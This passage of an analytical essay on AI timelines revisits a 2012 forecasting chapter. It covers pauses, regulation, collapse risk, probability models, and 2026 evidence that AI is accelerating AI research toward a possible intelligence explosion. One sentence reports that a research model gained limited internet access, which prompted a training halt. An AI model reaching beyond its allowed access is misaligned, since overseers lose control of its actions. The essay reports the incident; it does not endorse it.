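Muehlhauser and Salamon's other example, a stable world dictatorship, could in principle stop AI research at any stage. They cited the economist Bryan Caplan, who, in a chapter he quoted on Econlib (2008), gave a 5% probability to a world totalitarian government emerging within the next thousand years and lasting at least a thousand years. Spread evenly over the first thousand years, that comes to less than 0.5% between 2012 and 2100. The relevant probability is higher, because a dictatorship that lasted only fifty years could also delay AI, but there are reasons not to raise it very far. Caplan noted in an earlier Econlib post (2005) that the main totalitarian regimes of the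 past did not last very long. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that such a regime would first have to dominate a substantial fraction of the world and then entrench itself, both of which are difficult. A dictator might also want AI very much, for surveillance and weapons.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, that called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. No leading developer agreed to pause.

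On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the government now runs a licensing system in practice, although the president's executive order disclaims one. However, the withdrawal concerned finished models, not the training of new ones.

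OpenAI interrupted training twice. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). The company also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that stricter safety requirements are slowing its releases.

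The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, so they would have delayed human-level AI by less than a month even if every developer had joined in. OpenAI's new reviews could matter more, since they apply to every new model. To prevent human-level AI rather than delay it, restrictions would have to hold for years against every developer capable of building it, including those in countries that had not agreed to them.

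Nothing of that kind is in force, but some people in Congress want the government to have the legal power to slow AI down. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of them law, that would each let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Only the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

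On November 30, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise a limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026). They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

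Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. This is a serious objection because rivals are unlikely to keep an agreement if they can't check that the others are keeping it.

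Altman and Brockman's limits would restrict how far AI goes beyond human ability, so, like Goertzel's Nanny AI, they would mostly affect what happens after human-level AI. A badly chosen metric could slow development earlier, though.

Disinclination is still a factor. Chalmers thought people might become more reluctant as AI came closer, and the burst of activity in 2026 fits that view. A forecaster who looked only at 2012 to 2025 would have missed it. But the race to be first also intensifies as AI comes closer, and for now it seems stronger than the reluctance.

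### Societal collapse

A disaster that shut down universities, factories and power stations would stop AI research along with the rest of science. By 2026, a smaller disruption might stop the most advanced work. So few companies make the memory that AI chips need that a war that hit a few factories could halt the growth of training compute while society elsewhere carried on.

The COVID-19 pandemic is the largest worldwide shock since 2012. It closed offices and factories, shrank the world economy by about 3% in 2020 and contributed to a chip shortage, but AI research continued. OpenAI introduced GPT-3, the predecessor of ChatGPT's first model, in May 2020, and DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 made its breakthrough in predicting protein shapes that November. Training compute also kept growing. Researchers could work from home, and the computers they used could run with few people in the building.

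That is reassuring about pandemics of similar severity, but not about disasters in general, because the pandemic left power grids running and capital available. A long financial slump might slow AI progress more, since progress now depends heavily on spending.

As for a real collapse, there has been none in the fourteen years since the chapter appeared. This is much weaker evidence than it sounds. If the chance of a collapse is *p* each year, and the years are independent, then

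chance of 14 years without a collapse = (1 − *p*)^14

With *p* at 19%, this comes to about 5%. Fourteen quiet years therefore rule out, at the usual 95% level, only annual chances above about 19%, which hardly anyone believed in anyway. The smaller chances that people do disagree about have very different consequences by the end of the century:

| Annual chance of collapse | Chance of 14 years without one | Chance of at least one from 2027 to 2100 |
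|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 7% |
| 1% | 87% | 52% |
| 5% | 49% | 98% |
| 19% | 5% | almost 100% |

Under either the 0.1% or the 1% figure, we would have expected the past fourteen years to be quiet. But a collapse before 2100 is unlikely under the 0.1% figure and slightly more likely than not under the 1% figure.

A longer record helps only a little. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949, and the 77 years since then without a collapse rule out annual chances above about 3.8%. That still allows a 94% chance of a collapse by 2100. The record may also be biased, because people in a ruined society are less likely to be writing AI forecasts. To get a tighter estimate, a forecaster has to consider each kind of disaster separately, including how long science would take to recover from it.

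## Evidence from models: research effort and the step from list to forecast

Muehlhauser and Salamon's calculation with a weighted coin, which they put in a footnote, applies similar reasoning to AI itself. Someone tosses the coin once a year, with "AI" on one side and "no AI" on the other. Nobody knows the weighting, but by 2012 the coin had come up "no AI" 56 times in a row, once for each year since the Dartmouth conference. If the chance of AI is *p* each year, then

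chance of 56 years without AI = (1 − *p*)^56

With *p* at 10%, this comes to 0.3%, so the coin is very unlikely to be weighted that heavily toward AI. With *p* at 1% it comes to 57%, and with *p* at one in a million it is almost 100%. The record therefore does little to help decide whether to expect AI in 200 years or in 2 million.

The eleven factors are the kind of evidence that could adjust this starting point, but Muehlhauser and Salamon never used them to do so.

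### A worked example

The following adjustment is an illustration that does not appear in the chapter. It starts by treating every possible yearly rate of success as equally plausible before 1956. At a constant rate λ, the chance of getting through *t* years without AI is e^(−λ*t*), and adding this up over all values of λ gives 1/*t*. From the vantage point of 2012, with 56 years gone and 88 to go until 2100,

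chance of AI by 2100 = 1 − 56/144 = 61%

Under this rule, there is an even chance that the field will need at least as many more years as it has already had. Fallenstein and Mennen proposed a closely related model in 2013. According to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, they treated the field as about 60 years old and got a median wait of about 60 years until a clear sign that AI was imminent.

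The 61% depends heavily on the starting assumption. Another standard assumption, which weights each rate by 1/√λ and so favors low rates, gives 38% from the same 56 years.

The next step is to count research effort instead of years, as in the chapter's story about the ditch diggers. Muehlhauser and Salamon reported that the world's output of scientific publications grew by a third between 2002 and 2007, or 5.9% a year. If work on AI has grown at this rate since 1956 and continues to do so until 2100, researchers would do about 164 times as much work between 2012 and 2100 as they did before 2012, and the chance of AI by 2100 would rise to 99%.

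But discoveries may also get harder. If each unit of effort becomes 5.9% less productive a year, the two trends cancel out and the answer returns to 61%. Other rates give very different answers:

| Assumption | Chance of AI by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Count years only | 61% |
| Effort grows 5.9% a year, difficulty stays the same | 99% |
| Effort grows 5.9% a year, difficulty grows 2.9% | 94% |
| Effort and difficulty both grow 5.9% a year | 61% |
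| Effort grows 5.9% a year, difficulty grows 9.0% | 19% |
| Both grow 5.9%, with a 20% chance that work stops for good at the outset | 49% |

The table uses only three of the chapter's factors: accelerated science, depletion of low-hanging fruit and disinclination. Someone who accepted all three could still defend any answer from 19% to 99%. The factors also interact. If difficulty stays the same, a 20% chance that work stops accounts for nearly all the remaining doubt, but if difficulty grows 9.0% a year, that chance hardly matters. A list of factors doesn't give their sizes or show how they combine, and the answer depends on both.

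### Harder discoveries, faster science

In 2012, Muehlhauser and Salamon had some evidence for both opposing trends in the table. They cited studies by Samuel Arbesman and Benjamin Jones of fields where low-hanging fruit is being depleted and each discovery takes more effort than the last, but they wrote only that AI might turn out to be one of these fields. Their main evidence for accelerated science was the rise in publications, much of it from countries such as China and India.

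Publication counts are weak evidence that science is speeding up, because they measure activity rather than discovery. If discoveries were getting harder, universities might hire more scientists to keep up the pace, which would also increase the number of papers.

Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti argued for a slowdown in another chapter of the same book. They did not find the philosophical objections to human-like AI compelling, but they thought the recent history of neuroscience and AI pointed away from accelerating progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, wrote a reply to them. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he suggested a way to make such disputes easier to settle. Each side would write down a curve for the return on investment in intelligence and state which curves it thought history had already ruled out. Such curves would have shown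 the size of effects, which is missing from Muehlhauser and Salamon's list, as well as their direction.

Researchers have since found that discoveries do get harder in many fields. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed substantially more research labor to sustain the same rate of progress. They also note that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold. That is about 6.8% a year, close to the 5.9% in the worked example.

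It was a real concern that discoveries would get harder once the easy ones had been made, and for most of the past century societies dealt with this by training more scientists, which is slow and expensive. Unlike a discovery about crops or computer chips, a discovery about AI might add researchers, in the form of AI systems, who could help make the next one.

### When AI does the research

Muehlhauser and Salamon's entry on accelerated science concerned human scientists, but by 2026 AI systems were doing much of the work of building AI. Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, cite Anthropic's figures on its own research and development. AI systems completed 1% of that work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August.

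AI can do more of the work without speeding it up, since people may spend the time they save on checking. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, therefore tried to measure the pace of progress itself. It estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

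*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's data on computing, staffing and the performance of its released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. They tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80% of it, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

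"Twice as fast" is a rough figure. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Lorica reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where progress may be faster than in messier work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders can't check it.

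Even so, it is better evidence than anyone had in 2012 for any of the eleven factors. METR's researchers had access to internal data, and the result seems to have surprised them, since Mowshowitz writes that they had not expected a substantial acceleration.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's researchers, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), thought it plausible that models from July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.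 In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

The effect of faster research on an AI timeline depends on whether the speed-up keeps growing. In the simplest version of the worked example, the coin had come up "no AI" 70 times by the end of 2026. That version now gives a 51% chance of AI by 2100, down from 61% in 2012, because each year without human-level AI counts as "no AI" regardless of the progress made. Doubling the pace of research from now on raises the figure to 68%, and a tenfold increase raises it to 91%. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

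### Will the acceleration compound?

The philosopher Toby Ord sets out the standard way to model this question. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that economists use for the growth of technology:

rate of improvement in *A* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each one. The exponent λ is at most 1 and reflects duplicated work, since doubling the number of researchers working at once less than doubles their output. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Economists call this "fishing out", which is the same as the depletion of low-hanging fruit.

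With a fixed number of human researchers, fishing out keeps lowering technology's percentage growth rate. But suppose AI does all the research and *A* stands for how efficiently it uses computing power. Each doubling of *A* then doubles the number of AI researchers that the same computers can run. The larger workforce multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^λ, while fishing out divides it by 2^β, so the rate rises only if λ is larger than β. If λ were 0.7 and β were 0.5 (made-up values), the growth rate would rise by 15% with each doubling, and if the values were swapped, it would fall by 13%.

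Chan and colleagues express the same balance as a single number, the "returns to research effort". Progress accelerates if the number is above 1, because the growing workforce more than offsets diminishing returns, and slows if it is below 1. They cite Ho and Whitfill's estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If the number stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

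Many things could slow this process, however, including limited computing power, which researchers need for experiments as well as for running their AI assistants. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, improvements in software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows yet whether experiments must grow this way. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at large scale, but researchers may get better at extrapolating from them.

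Progress is also limited by what Ord calls the generation time, the time it takes for one AI system to produce its successor and for the successor to start work. In some models, growth approaches infinity at a particular date. Ord proves that this can't happen unless the generation time shrinks rapidly toward zero, however large each improvement is. A training run alone can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, although developers can also improve an existing model without training a new one from scratch. Ord's result rules out only the most extreme kind of growth, so progress could still be faster than exponential for as long as developers kept shortening the cycle.

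These models mostly begin at the point where AI can do all of AI research, so their relevance to the date of human-level AI depends on whether AI reaches that point well before it reaches human level. Chan and colleagues think AI research may be among the first kinds of work to be fully automated, because it is mostly digital and often has clear measures of success. In that case the feedback could bring human-level AI forward by years. But if AI research draws on nearly every human ability, an AI that could do all of it would already be close to human level, and the feedback would mainly affect what came afterward. AI cannot yet do all of this research. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people could complete.

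Researchers disagreed about this before METR's assessment. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading AI companies. Company staff see more of the relevant evidence, but they have chosen careers that make most sense if progress is fast. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the interviews are more useful for the arguments they record than for estimating how common each view is.

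### Multiplying the obstacles

Another way to turn factors into a forecast is to write down everything that must go right and multiply the probabilities, as The Uncertain Future did for AI copied from the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, did this with ten conditions. They estimated each probability on the assumption that the earlier conditions had come true. Most of the conditions resemble an entry on the 2012 list:

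| Condition, by 2043 | Probability | Nearest entry in the 2012 list |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | Better algorithms |
| AI can learn faster than humans | 40% | Better algorithms |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | More hardware, an end to Moore's law |
| People invent cheap, capable robots and build them at scale | 60% | None |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% | More hardware |
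| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | Disinclination |
| AI itself does not cause a delay, for example by urging caution | 90% | Disinclination |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% | Societal collapse |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | Societal collapse |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | Societal collapse |

The product is 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders submitted their essay to a contest run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, whose judges had put the chance at about 10% to 45%. Despite their low estimate, both men expected "stunning advancements" in AI over the following twenty years, and Sanders worked at OpenAI.

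The five derailments correspond to two of the 2012 speed bumps. In the forecast, the chance of avoiding all five is 38%. Removing them would raise the final estimate only to 1.1%, because the five technical conditions are so unlikely to all be met.

The conditions are demanding partly because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were forecasting "transformative AGI", which had to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and which companies had to have deployed at scale. Muehlhauser and Salamon's definition of AI sets no limit on cost and doesn't require mass production. For a single, very expensive human-level system, only the conditions about algorithms and learning clearly apply, and their probabilities multiply to 24% before accounting for any derailment.

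One objection is that almost any long list of conditions produces a low probability. Ten conditions at 90% each give a combined probability of about 35%, and the ten must average about 79% to reach even 10% overall. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raised this objection themselves, writing that such a framework is "almost fated to produce low odds". They said it would be unfair if it overlooked alternative routes to the same result or failed to adjust each probability for the success of the earlier steps.

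They denied making either error. They argued that their conditions were general enough to cover many kinds of AI, apart from the assumption that it would run on ordinary transistors. They also said they had adjusted the probabilities. In a world on course for transformative AGI, they expected companies to build chip factories and power stations much faster than today, but they also expected higher risks of war and regulation, because a country that saw a rival about to gain such power might lash out.

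The defense is reasonable in principle but less convincing for running costs, the condition that lowers the answer most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought computer hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain and would improve by at most a factor of about 100 within 15 years. They were also pessimistic about AI rapidly speeding up that progress. They allowed for great uncertainty about how much computing AGI would need, but software improvements can reduce that amount, and METR has since found that AI is speeding up software research. The price of a given benchmark score has also been falling quickly. Both findings are reasons to raise the 16% estimate, though neither shows that human-level work will cost under $25 an hour by 2043, since reaching a benchmark score is not the same as doing a day's work.

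A reader who rejects the 0.4% estimate can at least change the 16% to 50% and see that the result is still only 1.2%. Readers can't test the 2012 list this way, but it does include accelerators, which are easy to leave out of a table of things that must not go wrong.

### Muehlhauser's later estimates

In 2013, Muehlhauser published a post called *When Will AI Be Created?* on the website of his institute, MIRI. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a discussion guide to a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, summarizes his argument, which largely followed the 2012 chapter's. He still distrusted expert surveys and hardware trends, and he thought that speed bumps from the 2012 list, or new incentives for developers, could substantially change when human-level AI arrives. He concluded that nobody should be confident that it would take less than 30 years, or that it would take more than 100.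 He also suggested ways to improve forecasts, including making numerical predictions and breaking complex questions into simpler ones.

Muehlhauser reused much of the list again in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (2015), which he wrote for Open Philanthropy and updated in 2016. Its list of "possible disruptions" includes all four speed bumps, still without weights, and breakthroughs in neuroscience, human enhancement and quantum computing, but leaves out more hardware, better algorithms and massive datasets. He may have omitted these because they were steady trends rather than disruptions, and he did discuss hardware elsewhere in the piece. But they did far more to shape the following decade than anything he kept, except a "tipping point in development incentives". He had named this factor in 2013 and now thought it might already be happening. Companies had begun to earn so much from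 small improvements in AI that they were investing heavily in research.

This time he gave a 70% confidence interval for the wait of 10 to 120 years, or roughly 2025 to 2135. He called the estimate unstable and said that if he forgot it and someone asked again, he might well answer 15 to 90 years. He did not derive either range from the disruptions.

Muehlhauser also doubted that arguing over individual factors changes people's forecasts. He wrote that almost no forecasters explained their reasoning in enough detail for someone else to find the number they disagreed about. In conversation, he sometimes seemed to change a person's mind about one part of the question, such as how to extrapolate from decades of low investment, but the person rarely changed their estimated date. He suspected that these estimates had never been based on the parts they discussed, and that the same might be true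 of his own.
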